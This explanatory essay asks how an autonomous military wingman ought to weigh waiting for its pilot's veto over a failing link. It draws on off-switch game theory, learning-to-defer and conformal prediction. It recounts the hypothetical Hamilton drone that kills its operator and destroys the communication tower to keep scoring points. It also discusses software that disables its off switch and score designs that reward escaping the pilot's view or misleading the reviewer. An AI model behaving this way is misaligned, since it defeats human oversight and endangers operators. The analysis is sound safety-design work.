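The Pentagon's directive limits what an American wingman may attack after its link fails, but many of a wingman's decisions do not involve weapons. For example, it may have to decide whether to leave its assigned area to shield the lead aircraft from an approaching fighter. It can act at once, ask the lead pilot and wait, or abandon the idea. Researchers have modeled this kind of choice mathematically, but for office software and hypothetical robots. Their models can be used to calculate the value of the pilot's veto and to show how that value falls when the pilot makes mistakes or the reply may never arrive.

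### What a veto is worth

A machine cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so software that pursues any fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine would do better to leave the switch enabled.

In their game, the machine considers a single action whose value to the human, U, is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. The machine has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

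Acting at once yields E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Without the human, the machine's best result is therefore the larger of E[U] and 0, written max(E[U], 0). Now suppose that the human knows U and always chooses correctly. Waiting then yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

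E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the area to shield the lead aircraft is worth +10 if the approaching fighter is a real threat (probability 0.7) and −20 if it is a decoy (probability 0.3), because the wingman has then left a gap for others to use. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the lead pilot knows which case it is and vetoes only the bad one, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The veto adds 6 points, even though the software correctly rated acting above doing nothing.

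The veto has this value only because it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with a bolt of lightning, which might also stop the machine, but regardless of whether the action is good or bad. If lightning stopped the wingman half the time, waiting would yield half of 1, or 0.5, instead of 7. Similarly, when a radio fails by chance, the silence gives no information about whether the action was a good idea.

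The proof makes assumptions that are optimistic for an aircraft in combat. It assumes that the machine's only aim is the human's benefit, the human knows U, asking has no drawbacks, the reply always arrives, and there is only one decision to make. It also assumes that the human's answer is the machine's only way to learn more about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with another source of information, a machine might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding. A wingman's own radar is such a source. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning at all, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

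### A pilot who makes mistakes

The case for deference depends on the human's judgement as well as the machine's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would give it almost no information about its driving. In the extreme case, a machine certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for an imperfect one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a related proof that a machine facing an imperfect human will leave its switch working only if the machine is uncertain.

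Between these extremes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the lead pilot allows the good move in the illustration 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so waiting still yields about 6.1.

When the machine's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the machine's best choice alone is:

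Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is a human decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in those corrections, and the second is the average loss if they came at random. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the machine is unsure and the human's approval depends on how good the action actually is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

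That extension matters here because a pilot with a bad link can err on important questions as well as trivial ones. If the display is a minute out of date and still shows the enemy fighter flying away, the pilot may confidently veto the most important move of the mission. A simple alternative is to assume that the pilot gives the wrong answer with the same probability, e, whatever the stakes. A wrong refusal forfeits 10 points and a wrong approval loses 20, so a reply is worth 7 − 13e on average. At an error rate of 10%, that is 5.7 points. The value falls to 1 at about 46%, which is the same as acting without asking.

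Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Extra doubt gave it a stronger reason to wait but made the result less valuable, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. Making a wingman's software extremely doubtful so that it always defers would probably make it less useful, especially because a wingman has many possible actions.

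The aim should therefore be calibrated deference, which rises and falls with the operator's reliability and the stakes.

### When neither side sees everything

In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation, but the human is still perfectly rational and both sides still want the same outcome.

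One of their examples involves an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

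If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This helps because legacy code can do little harm, and a human who cannot see the code type would wrongly block it on version 1.0.

Always deferring can therefore be a mistake even when the human is rational and shares the machine's goal. A wingman is often in the assistant's position. If it can see that one manoeuvre risks little and another could be disastrous, but the lead pilot's display cannot show the difference, the wingman should ask only about the dangerous one. A human who knows the assistant's rule can also infer from being asked that the code is modern, and a lead pilot could likewise learn that a question means danger.

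Garber and colleagues prove two results about private information. The machine can always defer without any loss if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole truth. Full communication has the same effect, so a wingman that could send the pilot everything it saw could safely leave every decision to the pilot, while a pilot who could send the wingman everything could leave the decisions to the wingman.

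Between these extremes, deferral doesn't rise or fall steadily with information. In a variant of the file example, giving the human more detail about the operating system raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks about one type of code instead of two. In another game, an assistant with less information also asks less. A better display for the pilot could therefore mean the wingman should defer less often.

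The results on limited communication are also awkward, because allowing more messages can make the assistant wait either less or more often. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant sees one of three signals and can send the human a message before acting. With only one possible message, it cannot tell the human anything, and it does best by always waiting for a decision. With two, it can do best by sending a different message for each of two signals and waiting, then acting alone when it sees the third. With three, it again does best by always waiting.

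The published payoffs for the two-message game produce a tie. The assistant averages 9.75 whether it acts on the third signal or always waits and uses one message for two signals. But reducing both losses from acting on the third signal by a quarter breaks the tie in favour of acting, so the general result still holds.

More information or more possible messages never lower the best achievable payoff in these games, even when they reduce deference. How often a wingman defers is therefore a poor measure of communication quality. The payoff result depends on the human taking account of what the machine's question implies. When Garber and colleagues modelled a human who ignores this, giving the human more information sometimes made the outcome worse, so a machine could have a reason to keep its operator less informed.

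"Limited communication" in this work means that there are only a few possible messages, and every message sent arrives. The theorems do not cover jamming, delay or lost replies.

### Putting a price on silence

To add a bad link to the example, suppose that a reply arrives in time with probability p, that asking lowers the payoff by 0.5 because of the delay and the demand on the pilot's attention, and that the software aborts if no reply arrives in time. Asking then yields 7p − 0.5, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from acting at once when p is above 1.5/7, or about 0.21. Asking is better even over a fairly bad link because acting on the pilot's answer yields much more than acting on the software's guess.

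Now raise the loss from a mistaken departure to 40. Acting yields 7 − 12 = −5, so aborting is better than acting alone, and silence never justifies leaving the area. Asking is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.07. Mistakes by the pilot raise both thresholds:

| Pilot's error rate | Lowest useful p if the loss is 20 | Lowest useful p if the loss is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
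| 30% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.83 | Asking is never worthwhile |

When asking is not worthwhile, the wingman should act at once if the loss is 20 and abort if it is 40. So when the stakes are high, a bad link and a badly informed pilot are reasons to abort the move rather than to give the wingman more independence.

When the loss is 20, asking, waiting, and then leaving the area if nobody answers scores higher than aborting on silence. It would yield 7p + (1 − p) − 0.5, an improvement of 1 − p. A designer who trusts the numbers would choose this rule.

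But the extra gain assumes that the link is equally likely to fail whether or not the threat is real, which may not hold if the enemy is jamming it. Suppose the link fails 20% of the time when the approaching fighter is a real threat and 60% of the time when it is a decoy, because the enemy jams the radio to make the trick work. After silence, the probability that the threat is real drops from 70% to about 44%, and leaving the area is worth about −6.9 instead of +1. The right decision therefore depends on two failure rates that the enemy controls and the designer can only guess. Aborting on silence gives up at most one point if the link fails by chance, and it protects against a much larger loss if the silence is part of a trap.

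Researchers now use similar calculations for AI agents based on language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent weigh how much a question is likely to improve its decision against the mental effort it demands of the user. The paper contrasts this with a fixed confidence threshold, which doesn't account for the stakes. Confidence of 80% may be enough for choosing a route around a cloud but far too low for leaving a tanker undefended.

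Timing matters as well as confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) stresses "earliness", or whether a warning of uncertainty comes while the agent can still recover. If a wingman detects its uncertainty only two seconds before it must turn, p is close to zero even on a perfect link. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent that has sent a question to an unavailable human can do better by continuing to search for the answer itself. A wingman could, for example, turn its sensors towards the approaching fighter while it waits.

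### How long to wait

The calculation so far considers only whether a reply arrives. A real wingman also has to choose how long to wait, and whether to take the decision back if the pilot stays silent. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe a method for planning these choices, which they developed for software assistants at the University of Southern California in 2000. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for research talks.

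An early version of the assistant learned from examples when to hand a decision to its user. It then waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out had expired, and another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

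These failures are relevant to a lost-link timer. A fixed time-out ensures that a decision gets made, but it applies regardless of whether the software is fit to make that decision or how serious a mistake would be.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. A third kind of step, D, changes the team's arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. In HDA, the agent asks the human, then gains time, and finally decides for itself.

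The formula scores each strategy by the quality of the decision minus a penalty for the delay, averaged over all the times at which a reply might come. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next second, multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be, exceeds the penalty for waiting another second.

In the illustration, a perfect reply is worth 7 and the wingman's own decision is worth 1, a difference of 6. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the link is working, in which case a reply takes 10 seconds on average, with the same chance of arriving in each second. Each second of waiting now lowers the score by 0.2, which replaces the flat penalty of 0.5. At first, the chance of a reply in the next second is about 8%, so waiting that second gains nearly 0.5, more than the penalty. As the silence continues, it becomes more likely that the link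 is dead. After about 21 seconds, the chance that it still works has dropped to one in three, and another second gains only 0.2, which no longer exceeds the penalty, so the wingman should stop waiting.

On average this plan yields about 3, compared with 1 for acting at once. It uses the wingman's own estimate without adjusting it, so it applies only where silence is not evidence of a trap. If silence might be such evidence, the wingman should use the same calculation but abort when the time runs out.

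If each second of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back, because its prospects are no worse after an hour than they were at the start. Taking it back makes sense when the harm from waiting accelerates, as it does when an enemy fighter gets closer, or when silence makes a reply seem unlikely. Gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the human is almost certain to answer or almost certain not to. A wingman could gain time by moving to the edge of its area, from which it could still carry out either decision.

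The new assistants ran for about seven months and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. The team also generated random groups of decision-makers on a computer, and in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. These results are good evidence that one fixed time-out is too crude, but weaker evidence about combat, because nobody was trying to deceive the assistants and the worst outcome was that a colleague got annoyed.

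The method also depends on knowing the chance of a reply, how well each decision-maker chooses and the harm a delay would cause, which engineers can try to learn from data. The review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the approach for modern AI agents and adds that the models must account for uncertainty about permissions, human availability and whether an action can be reversed.

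### Weapons and fixed limits

If a wingman used the same sum to decide whether to fire, it could fire without permission whenever the expected benefit was high enough. Law and policy restrict this, and there is also a mathematical reason to keep firing out of the sum.

Suppose that shooting down an enemy is worth 10 and shooting down an airliner is worth −1,000. Firing has a positive expected value if the chance that the target is hostile exceeds about 99%. Software that reports 99.5% would fire, for an expected gain of about 5. If enemy deception has reduced the true chance to 95%, the same shot has an expected value of about −40. The decision depends on the gap between 95% and 99.5%, but engineers would find that gap very hard to measure in advance, and the enemy is working to change it. Increasing the loss to 100,000 would only raise the threshold, and the software would still fire if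 it reported 99.995%.

A fixed prohibition removes the threshold, so the wingman may not release a weapon without valid authorisation, however favourable the estimate. The software chooses the best of the remaining actions. Scerri and colleagues let users of their assistants forbid an action in given circumstances, and some users forbade moving meetings to lunchtime. The planning software had to find the best strategy with zero probability of breaking the rule. It also avoided earlier steps that might lead to a situation where every action was forbidden.

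For a wingman ordered to stay south of a line, that would mean turning away before an approaching airliner leaves it with no permitted move. A ban on unauthorised firing rarely causes this problem, because the wingman can always hold fire.

Some theorists would give the same protected status to obeying a human stop command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference strictly above the reward for completing the task, so no amount of success can justify disabling the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a similar structure. On a non-Archimedean scale, some losses are so serious that no number of lesser gains can outweigh them.

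Strictly ranking outcomes can prevent a machine from acting at all. Every flight with a live missile has a tiny chance of an accidental launch, so if avoiding that outcome outranked everything else, the wingman could never take off with one. The strict limit should therefore apply to what the software may command, which engineers can state precisely and check. The remaining risk of an accident should be included in the ordinary comparison of harms and benefits.

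A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, for example when the lead pilot is under attack and unable to speak. People can authorise exceptions in advance, but the software should not be able to authorise its own by calculating that the benefit is large enough.

### A score that rewards losing contact

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that attacked its operator. He described the event as a simulated test, according to PolitiFact. In his account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. The drone scored points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes refused strikes. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower used to send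 the refusals, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

No such test took place. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Verdict reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton maintained that the result was "a plausible outcome". The story is not evidence that any real drone has behaved this way, but we can check its logic with arithmetic.

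Take the earlier numbers and apply them to strikes. Of the strikes that the drone proposes, 70% are good and worth +10 to the operator, and 30% are mistakes worth −20. The operator approves the good ones and refuses the rest. The drone's score, however, is 10 points for every site it destroys, mistaken or not:

| What the software maximises | Link working | Link lost, silence means fire | Link lost, silence means hold fire |
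|---|---|---|---|
| Points for destroyed sites | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to the operator | 7 | 1 | 0 |

If the drone fires when the operator is silent, losing contact raises its score from 7 to 10 while the value to the operator falls from 7 to 1. The operator's refusals are only an obstacle to software that maximises the score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that a veto only hinders a machine that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as having no corrective value. The off-switch game instead assumes that a refusal is evidence that the action was bad.

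Hamilton's imaginary trainers penalised one way of silencing the operator but still rewarded silence, so the drone found another way. Requiring a drone to hold fire when it loses contact removes that reward. Losing the link then reduces its score from 7 to 0, so software that maximises the score should protect the tower. This is another reason why a wingman should never gain authority when it loses contact.

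Counting only authorised strikes would also help, but the software would then score more whenever the operator approved a strike, so it could gain by sending pictures that make a doubtful target look hostile. Scoring strikes after an independent review of the targets would reduce that incentive, provided the reviewers did not rely only on pictures the drone had chosen.

A badly designed score could also reward behaviour that is much harder to notice than an attack on a tower. If a wingman were allowed to fire whenever it heard nothing from the lead pilot, a route behind a ridge, out of radio contact, could score higher than one in the pilot's view. The route behind the ridge would look like a sensible use of terrain on the pilot's display.

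## Training software to hand decisions back

Calculating whether to wait, act or abort requires numbers such as how often a lead pilot is right when the information on the cockpit display is ten seconds old. Since 2017, researchers have been building programs that learn from examples when to leave a decision to a person. Most of this work concerns images, text and robots, not aircraft.

### When the human is likelier to be right

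An older method, rejection learning, lets a program decline to answer when its confidence is low, for a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the penalty should depend on who decides next. If a program is bad at recognising a skin cancer that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, the program should still answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the program on the final decisions that it and the human make together, so it learns the human's weaknesses as well as its own.

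Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when every mistake is equally bad. The program should defer when

P(human is right | x) ≥ P(program's best answer is right | x)

where x is everything the program can observe. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Each training example contains a case, the right answer and the human's decision. If the human was right, training favours both the right answer and "defer". If the human was wrong, it favours only the right answer.

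Suppose a wingman has to judge whether a second contact is heading for the tanker. Its software is 80% sure, and the lead pilot gets such cases right 90% of the time, so the software should ask. Mozannar and Sontag's rule also allows a charge for asking, which can stand for delay. Here the charge is 3 percentage points, and all the numbers are invented:

| Age of the pilot's picture | Pilot is right | After the charge | Software alone | Better choice |
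|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 90% | 87% | 80% | Ask |
| 10 seconds | 82% | 79% | 80% | Decide alone |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 67% | 80% | Decide alone |

When replies can be lost, the rule for when to ask the pilot depends on what happens if no reply arrives. If the wingman falls back on its own answer, asking a well-informed pilot is worthwhile whenever a reply has more than a 30% chance of arriving. If the wingman instead misses its opportunity to respond, asking requires a 92% chance of a reply.

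The software must also be able to detect the quality of the link. Suppose the pilot is right 90% of the time over a good link and 60% over a bad one, and the training data contain equal numbers of decisions made over each. Software that cannot tell good links from bad ones learns that the pilot is right 75% of the time, so when it estimates that its own choice is 80% likely to be right, it never hands the decision back, even over a good link.

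*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of a pilot who drops in and out of contact. The program it describes keeps learning as experts come and go and their accuracy changes. In one test, the program sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with three simulated experts, each of whom knew two categories and guessed at the rest. Although the categories each expert knew changed during the test, the program still sent most articles to experts who got them right.

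Two features of this work would not suit a wingman. The program knows which experts are available before it chooses, whereas a wingman in jammed airspace finds out only by asking. Learning may also take too long. In the general case, the upper bound on how far the program falls short of the best fixed rule, on average, shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of decisions. Making that bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many decisions, so most of the learning would have to happen in simulation.

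*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, October 2026), by members of the same group, drops the assumption that a program must use an expert's answer unchanged. It gives the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high. The forecasts are poor as given but useful once the program learns to subtract the error. The program requests an answer only when the expected improvement exceeds the fee, and it takes into account that its corrections are still improving. On four sets of test data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used answers unchanged.

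A wingman could use this to correct a pilot's reports. If the pilot's display runs ten seconds behind, every position the pilot gives will be out of date by a predictable amount, and the software can estimate the current one. Correcting orders the same way would be dangerous, because software that changes "stay" to "go home" when this pilot is usually too slow to withdraw is no longer deferring to the pilot.

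### Asking for help with a guarantee

Learning to defer requires records of human decisions. Another method, conformal prediction, needs only past cases with known answers and comes with a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one metal, the robot should ask which one.

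The language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide how much confidence is enough, the researchers collected about 400 example situations, called the calibration set, and labelled the right option in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model had little confidence in that option.

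For a target of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores and uses the 341st smallest as the threshold. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. It acts if one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 401 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st smallest score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%, and in those cases the robot keeps the right option. KnowNo adjusts the threshold so that this 85% guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn.

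In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks and asked for help on 58% of the steps. With a simpler method that added up the model's raw confidences, the arm completed 72% of its tasks and asked for help on 72% of the steps. Without help, it completed 38%.

The guarantee holds even with a weaker language model, because the system then asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, switching to a weaker model raised the share of cases needing help from 67% to 86%. That is tolerable in a kitchen, but a lead pilot with four wingmen could not answer so many questions. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers and answers correctly.

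### Jamming and unfamiliar situations

The counting argument fails if the new situation does not come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose engineers calibrate a wingman to keep the right option 85% of the time on exercises with working links, and a fifth of the situations in a war involve jamming and decoys that the exercises lacked. If the software discards the right option in all of these, it keeps the right option in only 68% of situations overall.

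*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on how far the rate can fall, based on the distance between the two sets of conditions. In this example the limit is 20 percentage points. But according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), no method can guarantee the target rate under arbitrary new conditions, and the distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the probabilities involved. An air force could hardly know those probabilities for an enemy's next tactic.

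Less dramatic changes also matter. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the operator's behaviour as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. Jamming could also change the pilot's behaviour, because a pilot under attack answers differently from one in an exercise.

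Adding jammed missions to the calibration set does not ensure reliable performance under jamming, because the guarantee covers only the average across all situations. A wingman that keeps the right option in 95% of ordinary situations and 45% of jammed ones still averages 85% if a fifth of situations are jammed. Engineers should therefore calibrate separately for each link condition, which requires enough examples of each.

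Deception causes a worse failure, because a good decoy can make the software so confident in one wrong option that it does not ask the pilot. If the software does keep two options while the link is dead, the pilot cannot choose between them. It could then look for an action that is acceptable under both, such as moving to a position from which it can still protect the tanker if the contact is real.

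### A training scheme for a wingman

A wingman would have to learn about bad links and fallible pilots together, in simulation. The simulator would delay, drop, reorder and forge messages, and sometimes cut the link in only one direction. Some faults should be random and others coincide with attacks, so that the software does not learn to treat every silence as accidental. The simulated pilots would answer late, work from outdated information and make mistakes. They should also sometimes know things the wingman cannot observe, so that it does not learn to treat pilots as merely slow.

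Training would penalise both errors, needless waiting and wrongly acting alone:

| Simulated situation | Conduct to reward | Error to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot knows a contact is friendly and will answer in time | Wait for the answer | Acting first |
| The link is dead and an airliner is close | Turn away | Waiting for permission |
| An order arrives after the pilot has cancelled it by another route | Follow the cancellation | Carrying out the old order |
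| The pilot orders a patrol that the fuel will not allow | Report the problem and propose a shorter one | Silent compliance, or refusal without a reason |

The ratio of the penalties determines how independent the wingman becomes. If acting against the pilot's informed wishes loses 20 points and needless waiting loses 5, the software scores best by acting alone only when it is more than 80% sure the pilot would agree. The score should depend on what was actually happening, not on the simulated pilot's approval, and firing without authorisation should remain impossible.

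Researchers have tried several parts of this scheme separately. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) trains software for a remotely controlled robot arm with random delays in both directions. *GAE* (2026) gives a humanoid robot the age of the operator's movements. The robot receives only the delayed movement but is rewarded for matching the current one, so it learns to anticipate what the operator is doing now.

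Anticipation is valuable when a person steers a machine directly. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a person controlling a humanoid returned 80% of ping-pong balls with a delay of 50 milliseconds and 20% with a delay of 200 milliseconds. A wingman's anticipation needs a limit. Predicting where the pilot's hand is now is reasonable, but predicting that the pilot would have approved an attack by now replaces the pilot's decision with a guess.

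Late supervision also makes training less effective. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied robots that learn from an expert who takes over when they go wrong. If the expert grabs the controls just before a vehicle hits a tree, the software learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the road. A simulated humanoid trained on timely corrections averaged 2.14 terminations (attempts that ended in failure), compared with 6.69 when trained on the same number of very late corrections.

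Their remedy is to have the expert rate, on a four-point scale, how late each correction came. The software uses the ratings to infer which earlier actions led to trouble. In a highway simulation with human experts, 34% of runs using this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% using the standard method. The cars trained with the ratings also drove slightly more slowly. Test pilots could rate their own interventions in the same way after a flight.

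Engineers also have to decide how to label the moments when a wingman should have asked for help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared two ways of training a kitchen robot to request help. When every step was labeled, the robot requested help on 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% of those in successful ones. When only the outcome of the whole attempt was labeled, it requested help on about 11% and 1% of steps, and its first request came later. Detailed labels therefore catch more failures, but they cause more interruptions and require someone to judge every step.

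The idea of training with simulated operators who make mistakes comes from research on learning to defer, where Madras and colleagues tested biased and inconsistent operators. No published work appears to combine all these parts for an aircraft, and combining them may create new problems. For instance, software that learns to correct a pilot who responds late may also learn to discount a pilot who is right but slow.

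### Whether the conduct carries over

No simulator can include every way a link will fail, so the scheme's value depends on how the software behaves in situations it never trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) offers some evidence from language models. Training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone is quite different from acting. Training on documents that explain how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

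Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Similarly, a wingman trained and tested on the same list of link faults could score well without handling other faults any better. Engineers should keep whole types of fault, such as one-way loss, out of training and then test whether the wingman behaves sensibly when it meets them.

The encouraging half of the result is harder to apply to an AI wingman, because a program that learned air combat by trial and error, unlike a language model, cannot learn from a written explanation of why it should defer. Even for language models, good behaviour in fictional dilemmas is only limited evidence of how they would behave when an enemy is deliberately deceiving them.

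### Refusing an order

A wingman that reports having too little fuel for a patrol is declining an order, and some researchers want machines to do this more often. Guide dogs learn a version of this called intelligent disobedience, so a dog will not step into traffic even when its owner tells it to go forward. Coman and Aha's *AI Rebel Agents* (2018) uses the term "rebel agents" for programs that can refuse goals or plans they are given, or oppose what others are doing.

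In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) built a robot that checks an order before carrying it out. It considers whether it knows how to do the task, is able to do it, and should do it now, whether the speaker has the authority to order it, and whether doing it would break a rule. When a person told the robot to walk off the edge of a table, it objected that this was unsafe, but it complied after the person promised to catch it.

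The robot's refusal worked as a request for missing information, and the human kept the final say. When the link is broken, there is no guarantee that the pilot can supply that information or make the final decision. If a wingman objects and gets no reply, it still has an order it has assessed as mistaken, though the pilot may have had a good reason for giving it.

Critics can fairly object that software allowed to refuse bad orders has to judge which orders are bad, when deference is supposed to leave that judgement to the operator. An enemy could also exploit this permission, for example by faking an obstacle so that wingmen refuse to advance. Training that rewards some refusals may also produce others that nobody intended.

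The guide dog suggests a partial answer, because it stops but does not then lead its owner somewhere else. A wingman could likewise be allowed to refuse only by not acting, and only for reasons that engineers can list and test: it lacks the fuel or working equipment to carry out the order, the order breaks a limit set by higher authority, or the order has expired. It would have to report the reason at once. Danger to itself should not be a sufficient reason, and it should not be able to refuse an order to hold fire.

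These limits still leave hard cases, because a wingman can abandon its lead pilot by holding position as well as by flying away. But a pilot can predict most refusals from a short list of grounds for refusing, and could not do so from a general instruction to disobey bad orders.

### Adjusting authority and training people

Some researchers would let a machine's authority rise and fall during a mission. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a team in which a person and an AI system learn from each other. Their equation for the rate of change of the AI's authority, U, is:

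dU/dt = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In the scenario, the team has an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on a city's air defences would do too much harm to civilians for the military advantage it offers. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Later, trust collapses faster than the oversight in the model can reduce the AI's independence, and the AI abruptly loses authority. The score for a lawful balance is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the team would have to delay, replan or abort.

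Maathuis and Cools chose the values themselves and used no human participants, so the 44% comes from their equations, not from measurements of real teams. The weights also restrain authority less than they appear to. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, even its maximum would subtract only 0.25 at the start, while trust and awareness add about 0.27, so authority would still rise. A wingman needs a rule in which severe uncertainty can outweigh any amount of trust, because a pilot may trust software that an enemy is deceiving.

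The simulated collapse does show a real danger, since a wingman that loses its authority halfway through an escort still needs a safe fallback.

Instead of changing the software, Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, wants soldiers to think of themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems, like handlers of military dogs, rather than as users. A handler would work with the system through training, missions and repair, and would try to trick or break it to learn when it fails. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision. The handler's role also settles who is responsible, since the handler answers for the decision to "take off the leash".

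Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A dog's mistake stays with that dog, whereas a network can spread one software error to many aircraft. People may also become too attached to machines they should be willing to lose. He cites a soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. He suggests keeping the same AI program while changing the vehicle that carries it, so that people can lose a vehicle without losing their partner.

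The proposal includes no experiment, and air forces would find parts of it difficult to carry out. Engineers changed the X-62A's software between flights, and a handler's instincts about one version may be wrong for the next. The lead pilot in a battle may also never have flown with the wingman before taking control of it. When the link fails, no handler can call the aircraft back, so a handler's experience is most useful before take-off, when deciding which tasks to give the wingman and which authority to withhold.

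Handlers could also improve the software's training. Learning to defer requires records of real people's decisions. Months of joint exercises would show how quickly particular pilots answer, what they get wrong, and how their speed and errors change when their displays are out of date. Simulated pilots based on those records would be more realistic than ones engineers invented.

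## Testing and proving that the aircraft defers

Training can make a wingman likely to defer, but nobody can tell from inspecting a trained neural network that it always will. Lead pilots need stronger evidence before they fly beside an armed wingman. For the most dangerous actions, engineers can provide it by having a much smaller program make the final check instead of the trained software.

### A simple monitor around complicated software

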